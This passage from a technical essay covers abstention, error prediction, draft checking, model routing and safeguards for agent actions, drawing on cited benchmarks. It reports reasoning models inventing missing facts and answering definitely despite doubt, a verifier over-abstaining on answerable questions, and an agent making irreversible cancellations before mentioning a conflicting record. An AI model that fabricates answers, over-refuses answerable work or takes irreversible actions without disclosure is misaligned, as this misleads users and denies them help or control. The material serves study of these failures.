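With right-or-wrong grading, c is 0 and the threshold is k, so a length penalty can give a model a reason to abstain that it otherwise lacks. But on short questions the model can avoid the penalty by guessing, since "3 July" is no longer than "I don't know". The incentive to abstain should be strongest on tasks where even a bad attempt takes a lot of work. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), for example, reports that the Google model wrote an average of 62,000 tokens per task on the firm's set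 of general tests.

A higher threshold is sensible if k matches what the computation costs the operator. But the model will abstain too often if developers set the penalty above that cost, for example to discourage rambling, or if the user would gladly have paid for the attempt. Researchers could test for this by training the same model with and without a length penalty, then making both versions answer the questions they had declined.

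### AbstentionBench

Direct tests have mostly found too little abstention. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that models should not answer definitively. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise or depend on personal opinion. Others leave out essential information, such as a question about a dog's drug dose that omits the dog's weight. The researchers made some of the mathematics and science questions by deleting the information before the final question.

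A small language model classified each response as an abstention or not, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The main measure was recall, which is how often the tested model abstained when it should have. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. The Llama model with 405 billion parameters had almost the same average recall as the one with 8 billion.

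The most surprising result was that models trained to reason at length abstained less. Kirichenko and colleagues compared DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1 with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, even on mathematics and science. They often invented information missing from the question, and sometimes expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite answer. When s1.1 had more tokens for reasoning, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed level on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 at different levels of reasoning effort were mixed.

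The researchers suggest that training rewards favour definite answers, which is consistent with the argument about right-or-wrong grading. They found a similar pattern in Tülu 3, a model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention fell after the reinforcement learning stage, which used problems with checkable answers.

AbstentionBench also measures precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were appropriate. Precision was generally high, which is some evidence against widespread over-abstention. But a model can have high precision and still decline many answerable questions. If it declines 450 of 900 unanswerable questions and 30 of 100 answerable ones, its precision is 94%, although it declined 30% of the questions it should have answered.

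The benchmark also labels questions by whether anyone could answer them, not by whether a particular model would get them right. If a model declines an answerable question it would have got wrong, its precision score falls, even though declining may have been a good decision. The results are therefore weak evidence about abstention on predicted errors. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures don't describe current ones.

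### A verifier that withheld too much

Adding a check can make a model that abstains too little abstain too much. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) altered questions about images and documents so that about half had no reliable answer, for example by hiding part of a diagram. They tested three models alone and then in a system where a second agent, the verifier, could approve the first agent's answer or replace it with "I don't know". The table gives results for 553 science and technology questions, without and with the verifier. The last column shows how much the number of right answers fell.

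| Model | Answerable, right | Unanswerable, declined | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.7% → 38.2% | 1.2% → 82.9% | 37% |
| GPT-5 | 68.3% → 53.6% | 4.9% → 61.7% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 50.0% → 36.0% | 4.0% → 56.2% | 28% |

The models almost never abstained without the verifier. Adding it raised Claude's overall abstention rate from 0.5% to 65%, and the system declined roughly half of the answerable questions. Some of the lost accuracy may come from differences in the prompts, since the first agent's answers may have differed from those the model gave alone.

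When the researchers tried the simpler approach of warning Claude about the consequences of wrong answers, without a verifier, it declined 41.7% of the unanswerable questions, and its accuracy on the answerable ones fell by only 1 point. With the verifier, it declined twice as many unanswerable questions, but accuracy fell by more than 20 points. Whether the verifier is worthwhile depends on the penalty for a wrong answer and on how many unanswerable questions users ask.

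These losses were easy to measure because the benchmark includes the correct answer to every answerable question. An operator without an answer key could still estimate how many correct answers the verifier rejects by grading a sample of the rejected drafts.

### Abstention rates of current models

Some incentives have changed since *Why Language Models Hallucinate* appeared in September 2025. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists AA-Omniscience among the nine tests in the firm's general ranking of models, so wrong guesses can now lower a model's rank. Gemini 4 Argon has risen to a tie with GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis attributes the rise partly to fewer hallucinations.

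When the test came out in 2025, only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in October 2026 after removing questions that had become too easy. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads that version's leaderboard with 54, while Claude Opus 5.5 has 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 has 46.

The published scores also allow an estimate of how often two of these models abstain. Let a be the percentage of questions a model gets right and w the percentage it gets wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's score of 54 means that a − w = 54, and its hallucination rate of 11% means that w = 0.11 × (100 − a), so a is about 59 and w is about 5. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the leaderboard, 68%, and a score of 46, so 22% of its responses are wrong.

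| Model | Right | Wrong | No full answer | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% |

The fourth column includes partial answers as well as abstentions, and the risk excludes both. Gemini 4 Argon seems to be even more cautious. It has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but its score is not among the top three, so it must have left about half or more of the questions without a full answer.

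The two models in the table suit different users. Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher when a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains. Claude Fable 5.1 would score higher if a wrong answer lost less than about half a point, because it gives more right answers.

These figures don't show whether Gemini 4 Carbon abstains too often. If it had to answer the questions it now leaves unanswered and got 30% of them right, it would give 11 more right answers and 26 more wrong ones for every 100 questions asked, and its score would fall from 54 to 39. Abstaining would then be the better policy at this penalty, even though the model would withhold about a sixth of the right answers it could give. If it got 60% of them right, answering everything would raise its score to 61, and the model would be abstaining far too often. Artificial Analysis could find out by asking the same questions again and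 requiring an answer to each.

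## Combining prediction and checking

A system can both predict errors and check for them. Predictions take little computation, so the system can make one for every question and use it to decide whether drafting and checking an answer is worthwhile.

### The two-stage policy

The policy has four steps:

1. Estimate p, the chance that the model will answer correctly, before it writes anything.
2. If p is below a lower cut-off, decline.
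3. If p is above an upper cut-off, have the model answer, and release the answer without a check.
4. If p is between the cut-offs, draft an answer and check it. Release the draft if the check accepts it and withhold it otherwise.

The cut-offs depend on the scores and on the quality of the check. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −3, and writing any answer loses 0.05 points. Running the check loses no points, and it accepts 80% of right drafts and 20% of wrong ones.

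| Choice | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Decline | 0 |
| Answer directly | p − 3(1 − p) − 0.05 = 4p − 3.05 |
| Draft and check | 0.8p − 3 × 0.2(1 − p) − 0.05 = 1.4p − 0.65 |

Checking scores higher than declining when 1.4p − 0.65 > 0, or p > 0.46. It scores higher than answering directly when 1.4p − 0.65 > 4p − 3.05, or p < 0.92. The system should therefore decline when p is below 0.46, check when it is between 0.46 and 0.92, and answer directly when it is above 0.92. The penalty for drafting affects only the lower cut-off, because it applies whether or not the system checks the answer. If checking also carried a penalty of 0.1 points, the system should check only when p is between 0.54 and 0.88.

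Suppose a system receives 100 questions, of which 30 have a 95% chance of a right answer, 40 have a 60% chance and 30 have a 20% chance.

| Policy | Answers written | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100 | −71.0 |
| Answer only if the prediction is high enough | 30 | +22.5 |
| Check everything and release what the check accepts | 100 | +16.9 |
| Two-stage policy | 70 | +30.1 |

Checking every draft scores lower than prediction alone because it withholds good answers to easy questions and releases bad answers to hard ones. Most of that loss comes from ignoring the prediction once a draft exists. A system that checked every draft but also used p would release every answer to an easy question and none to a hard one, and would score 28.6. Skipping the 30 hopeless drafts adds only 1.5 more points, though it would add more if each draft took more off the score.

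The prediction can be rough, because checking a question that should have been declined or answered directly loses few points. If the model has a 40% chance of being right, checking loses 0.09 points compared with declining. At 95%, checking loses 0.07 points compared with answering directly. But at 60%, answering directly loses 0.84 points compared with checking. An operator who doubts the predictions should therefore widen the middle band, in which questions are checked. The operator also needs the random audits described earlier.

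The calculation assumes that the check accepts 80% of right drafts and 20% of wrong ones at every value of p. A check that mainly detects hard questions could reach those rates over a whole test set and still fail to separate right drafts from wrong ones among questions of similar difficulty. An operator should therefore measure the rates on questions inside the band.

Medicine has used the same structure for decades. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* traces it to a 1980 paper by Pauker and colleagues. A doctor does nothing if a disease is unlikely enough, treats without testing if it is likely enough, and orders a test if the probability is in between. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* explains that a test is useful only if its result could move the probability across the treatment threshold. If tuberculosis would still be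 probable after a negative result, the doctor can start treatment without the test.

### Routing and cascading

Many systems can choose among several models, either by routing or by cascading. Routing picks one model for each question in advance. Cascading runs models in a fixed order, usually from cheap to expensive, and stops when an answer seems good enough. Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2025), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, derived the best strategy of each kind and a combination of both, which they call cascade routing.

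Their router gives each model i a value of

q̂ᵢ(x) − λĉᵢ(x)

and picks the model with the highest value. Here q̂ᵢ(x) is the estimated quality of the model's answer to question x, ĉᵢ(x) is its estimated cost, and λ sets how much quality a unit of cost is worth. A budget for the whole set of questions determines λ.

A cascade applies the same rule repeatedly, but updates the estimates after each answer. In one of the paper's examples, a cheap model has written a long answer at a cost of 1 and with 30% confidence, so the answer's estimated quality is 0.3. Running a second model would raise the expected quality to 0.6 at an additional cost of 2. With λ = 1, stopping is worth 0.3 − 1 = −0.7 and continuing is worth 0.6 − 3 = −2.4, so the cascade stops. With λ = 0.1, stopping is worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 and continuing is worth 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, so the cascade runs the second model. Cascade routing can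 also choose which model to run first and skip any of them.

The paper doesn't cover abstention, but the rule can include it by treating "I don't know" as an extra model with zero cost. With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, if scores are rescaled so that a wrong answer gets 0 and a right one gets 1, abstaining gets 0.75. The router then abstains unless some model's chance of being right, minus its cost, is above 0.75. This is Chow's rule with the cost of answering included. Drafting and checking is a cascade that runs the model first and can then fall back on "I don't know".

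According to Dekoninck and colleagues, cascading helps only if the estimate made after an answer is significantly more informative than the one made before it. Otherwise, sending each question straight to the most suitable model works better. The early estimate is still useful in a cascade because it indicates whether the models that haven't run yet are likely to do better.

They tested this on RouterBench, a collection of questions with stored answers from eleven models. They simulated the estimates by adding random noise to the true quality of each answer, with half as much noise for estimates made after the answer as for those made before it. The table shows the average quality over a range of budgets with five models. A strategy that ignores the question scores 69.2.

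| Strategy | Low noise | Medium noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 81.2 | 74.4 | 71.3 |
| Cascading with a fixed threshold | 82.3 | 73.0 | 69.5 |
| Optimised cascading | 83.1 | 75.2 | 70.2 |
| Cascade routing | 84.3 | 76.3 | 72.8 |

At high noise, routing beat both kinds of cascade even though the later estimates were more accurate than the early ones. A likely reason is that a cascade has to run the early models in its sequence even when they are unsuitable. The researchers then varied the two noise levels separately. Routing suffered most from noise in the early estimates, and cascading from noise in the later ones. Cascade routing did better than both at every setting, beating cascading by up to 8% and routing by up to 12%.

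On software problems from SWE-Bench, the gain was up to 14%. The researchers ran the benchmark's own tests on each solution, so the estimate made after each answer was perfect. With ten models, routing scored 40.5, optimised cascading 53.2 and cascade routing 54.1. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from checking, and the last 0.9 points could be due to chance. A real operator would have to write the tests, which the paper argues is often easier than fixing the problem.

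The fixed-threshold cascade scored only 38.5 on SWE-Bench despite the perfect check. With a pass-or-fail test, its only useful settings are to accept every solution or to accept only correct ones. If it accepts only correct ones, it runs every model on a problem that none of them can solve. An early estimate can prevent this by indicating when further attempts are hopeless.

Routing did better than cascading on a mixture of mathematics and programming questions, with models specialised in one or the other. Routing and cascade routing both scored 58.2, while optimised cascading scored 52.6, because the type of question was enough to predict which model would do well. On general-knowledge and reasoning questions, where the estimates relied on token probabilities and were poor, cascade routing gained at most 1.2%. Combining the two signals therefore helps little unless at least one of them is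 good.

### Acting early only when the prediction is reliable

A system can also use a prediction only where it has proved accurate and let the model write its answer otherwise. Ashok and May (2025) built such a system for Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*. The model normally reasoned in writing before choosing an answer from a fixed set. They trained a linear probe on the model's activations at the end of the prompt to predict which answer it would choose.

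They then set a confidence threshold with conformal prediction, a family of methods that use held-out examples to limit how often predictions are wrong. They chose the lowest threshold above which the probe was right on at least 90% of the held-out examples. If the probe's confidence on a new question reaches the threshold, the system returns the predicted answer and the model writes nothing. Otherwise the model reasons as usual. If no threshold gives 90% accuracy, the system never acts early.

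Across 27 datasets, this cut the computation for writing answers by 65% on average and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. The probe's mistakes did little harm because they tended to be on questions the model would have got wrong anyway. On question sets the probe had not seen in training, the savings rose to 81%, but accuracy fell by 2.3 points on average.

The threshold rule has a target of 90% accuracy on confident predictions but does not guarantee it. Unlike Geifman and El-Yaniv's method for image classifiers, the rule does not account for chance variation in the labeled examples. In one case, when the probe predicted whether the model would follow a required output format, its accuracy on confident predictions fell to 84%.

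The same method can predict whether the model will abstain. On two sets of answerable and unanswerable questions, the probe made confident predictions for 15% and 44% of the questions, and more than 90% of those predictions were correct. A system can use these predictions to save the computation of writing a refusal, but they don't show whether the refusal is justified, because they only predict what the model will do.

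Ashok and May trained the probe to predict wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy was close to chance. They suggest that a probe can't detect errors that the model has no information about. Other researchers' probes did predict errors on open trivia questions. Lucky guesses may partly explain the difference, because a model that picks one of four options at random is right a quarter of the time. A probe that accurately predicts a model's behaviour may therefore not predict its errors.

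### Alternatives to silence

A predicted error applies to a particular model, prompt and amount of computation. A system can change any of these before abstaining.

Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes in a router that chose between models and between amounts of reasoning. The options were two 7-billion-parameter models and GPT-OSS-20B at each of its three reasoning settings. Each option had a probe that estimated its chance of success, and the router subtracted a multiple of the option's cost, as in Dekoninck and colleagues' rule. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the router matched the 92% accuracy of the highest reasoning setting at about 70% lower cost. On AIME 2025, it matched the highest setting's 93% at about a third lower cost, though that test has only 30 problems. On GSM8K, it chose a small model that was as accurate as the highest setting and cost $0.34 instead of $2.40.

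Retrieval can help when the model lacks a fact. A system can search for documents, put them in the prompt and predict again. In the example with a penalty of 3, suppose a search takes 0.05 points off the score and raises p from 0.3 to 0.7. Searching, drafting and checking then score 1.4 × 0.7 − 0.65 − 0.05 = 0.28, compared with 0 for declining. The new prediction needs its own threshold, as explained earlier.

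Redrawing answers until the check accepts one is riskier. If a model has a 20% chance of being right on each attempt, half of the answers that the check accepts are wrong, however many attempts the system makes, and each released answer loses an average of 1 point. If the chance is 60%, 86% of the released answers are right. Redrawing then raises the average score per question from 0.19 to 0.34 if the attempts are independent, because the system no longer gives up after one rejection. An early prediction of the model's chance of being right is therefore useful for deciding whether to retry.

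A stronger model isn't always worth its cost, since models tend to fail on the same questions. In *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025) set two confidence thresholds for each model in a cascade except the last. If the model's confidence in its answer is above the upper threshold, the system returns the answer. If it is between the two, the question goes to the next model, and if it is below the lower one, the system abstains without calling the next model. The smaller model's check of its own answer thus also serves as a prediction of whether the larger model would fail.

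On six sets of questions, the average abstention rate rose by 4.1%, cost fell by 13.0% and errors fell by 5.0%, compared with cascades in which only the last model could abstain. Part of the fall in errors comes from answering fewer questions. A combined score that penalised errors, cost and abstention improved by 2.2% on average, ranging from 2% worse to 7.3% better. The gains were largest for users who care about cost and don't mind abstention much.

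### When there is nothing to check in time

A check can prevent harm only if it comes before the harm. This is easy for a factual question, because a draft answer has no effect until the user sees it. But an agent's action has consequences as soon as it happens. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) contrasts a chatbot's wrong statement, which a reader can notice and discard, with an agent's wrong action, which can permanently change a file or account and limit what later steps can correct.

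*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) includes a case where agents disclosed relevant information too late. The agents had to cancel a record when another record also matched the request. In one version of the task, Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the other match in its final message in 63% of the runs where it made an irreversible cancellation. A user could have used that message to choose the right record if it had come before the cancellation.

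If an action can be undone, a system can act first and check later. *GoEX* (2024) proposed this for agents, with a way to undo each action where possible and limits on the damage where not. For example, the system could save a copy of an email before deleting it. Undoing has strict conditions, however. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, require three for exact restoration:

- The system has a full record of the earlier state.
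- Whoever is responsible for the action can restore that state without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

Deleting a message that people have already read fails the third condition. Even a successful restoration can do damage. In the file experiments, restoring a saved copy erased changes someone else had made since it was saved.

One approach sorts tool calls into five classes, from reading data to effects that nobody can reverse, and uses a gate that requests approval before the agent makes a call in the three least reversible classes. On 1,209 recorded harmless runs, this gate would have requested approval about 1.6 times per run. The class labels are still drafts, and a reviewer using AI suggestions agreed with only 75 of 148 labels.

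Reversibility changes the threshold as well as the timing. If undoing a wrong edit loses a fifth of what a right one gains, then c = 0.2, and the agent should act when p is above 0.17, provided that someone will notice the mistake. If a wrong deletion loses 99 times what a right one gains, p has to be at least 0.99. Accuracy at that level is hard to establish, because an operator would have to see about 300 actions with such a prediction succeed in a row to be 95% confident that their failure rate is below 1%.

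A system can check the result of a long agent task only after finishing the whole attempt. If the penalty for an attempt is 0.3 points instead of 0.05, the lower cut-off in the two-stage policy rises from 0.46 to 0.64. If the penalty is above 0.69, this check is not worth using at any p, and the system should either decline at the start or do the task and deliver the result unchecked.

In such tasks, the decision has to depend more on the prediction, but the evidence that it can is weak. In *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied 499 tasks in which an agent had to find the files relevant to a software problem. A simple forecast made before the agent started had an AUROC of 0.481 on software projects that were not in the forecast's training data, which is no better than chance. They also restarted agents from intermediate points and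 compared the outcomes. How much the outcomes varied depended mainly on the task. How far the agent had got and which tool it was using had no clear effect. More frequent checks may therefore add less than a better forecast for the whole task. Earlier experiments with coding agents showed that the models' own predictions were slightly better than chance on patches.

Tight time limits can also rule out checking a finished answer. Predicting an error from the question takes milliseconds, whereas a reasoning model can take minutes to finish an answer. Even with a fast model, a chatbot that displays each word as it writes it can't check a full answer before the user sees any of it, so it can either decline at the start or retract a statement that the user has already read. Short factual answers are an exception, because the system can write and check one before displaying anything.

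### Rehearsing an action

A designer can often give a system something to check before an action takes effect, for example by having the agent act first in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes coding agents in the style of OpenAI's Codex that run each task in their own cloud sandbox, with a copy of the files and limited network access. A system can run tests there and discard the copy if they fail. The action in the sandbox then serves as the draft in the two-stage policy, and the resources it uses count as the resources spent on drafting.

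*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) uses a sandbox to observe an action's effects instead of having a model predict them. In its example, an agent is about to publish a document that still contains confidential details. Publishing it in the sandbox shows that the details would be disclosed, so the agent can revise the document and try again before anything reaches the live system.

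When an environment can't be copied, such as another company's website, a model can simulate its response instead. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) gives the example of a web agent that generates the page it expects after clicking "Purchase" and changes its plan if that page shows an unintended charge. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), a model that compared real and simulated runs of a coding agent could barely tell them apart, picking the simulated run as real 49.5% of the time. A realistic response may still differ from the one the real website would give, so a rehearsal based on a simulation is still a prediction, although a more detailed one than a single percentage.

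A reviewer can also assess the plan without running anything. Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, compared several kinds of review in a simulated chemical plant with 20 combinations of faults. A language model proposed actions, such as starting a spare pump, and one of these methods decided whether to carry them out:

- A second call to the same model judged the proposal.
- Fixed rules checked the evidence, the agent's authority and the operating procedures.
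- A copy of the simulated plant ran for 30 minutes with the proposed action.

Without any agent, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 cases. For three of the four models tested, the reviewed versions reduced this to between 5 and 8. For the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, the plant stopped in 13 cases without a review, 7 with the fixed rules and 15 with the model's own judgment. The difference between 13 and 15 is too small to show that the model's review did harm, but it didn't help. The copy of the plant matched the simulated original exactly, so the results are weak evidence of how a less accurate copy would perform.

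A plan review can also cover how to undo an action. *POLAR* (2026) works out the recovery steps and shows them to the reviewer before approval. The reviewer can then reject an action because its recovery plan is inadequate, even if the action looks correct.

The chemical plant also shows that doing nothing isn't always safe. Chow's rule gives abstention a score of 0, but if abstaining loses a points, the agent should act when

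p ≥ (c − a) / (1 + c)

With c = 3 and a = 2, the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.25. An agent that abstains whenever it is unsure could then cause most of the losses the threshold was meant to prevent.
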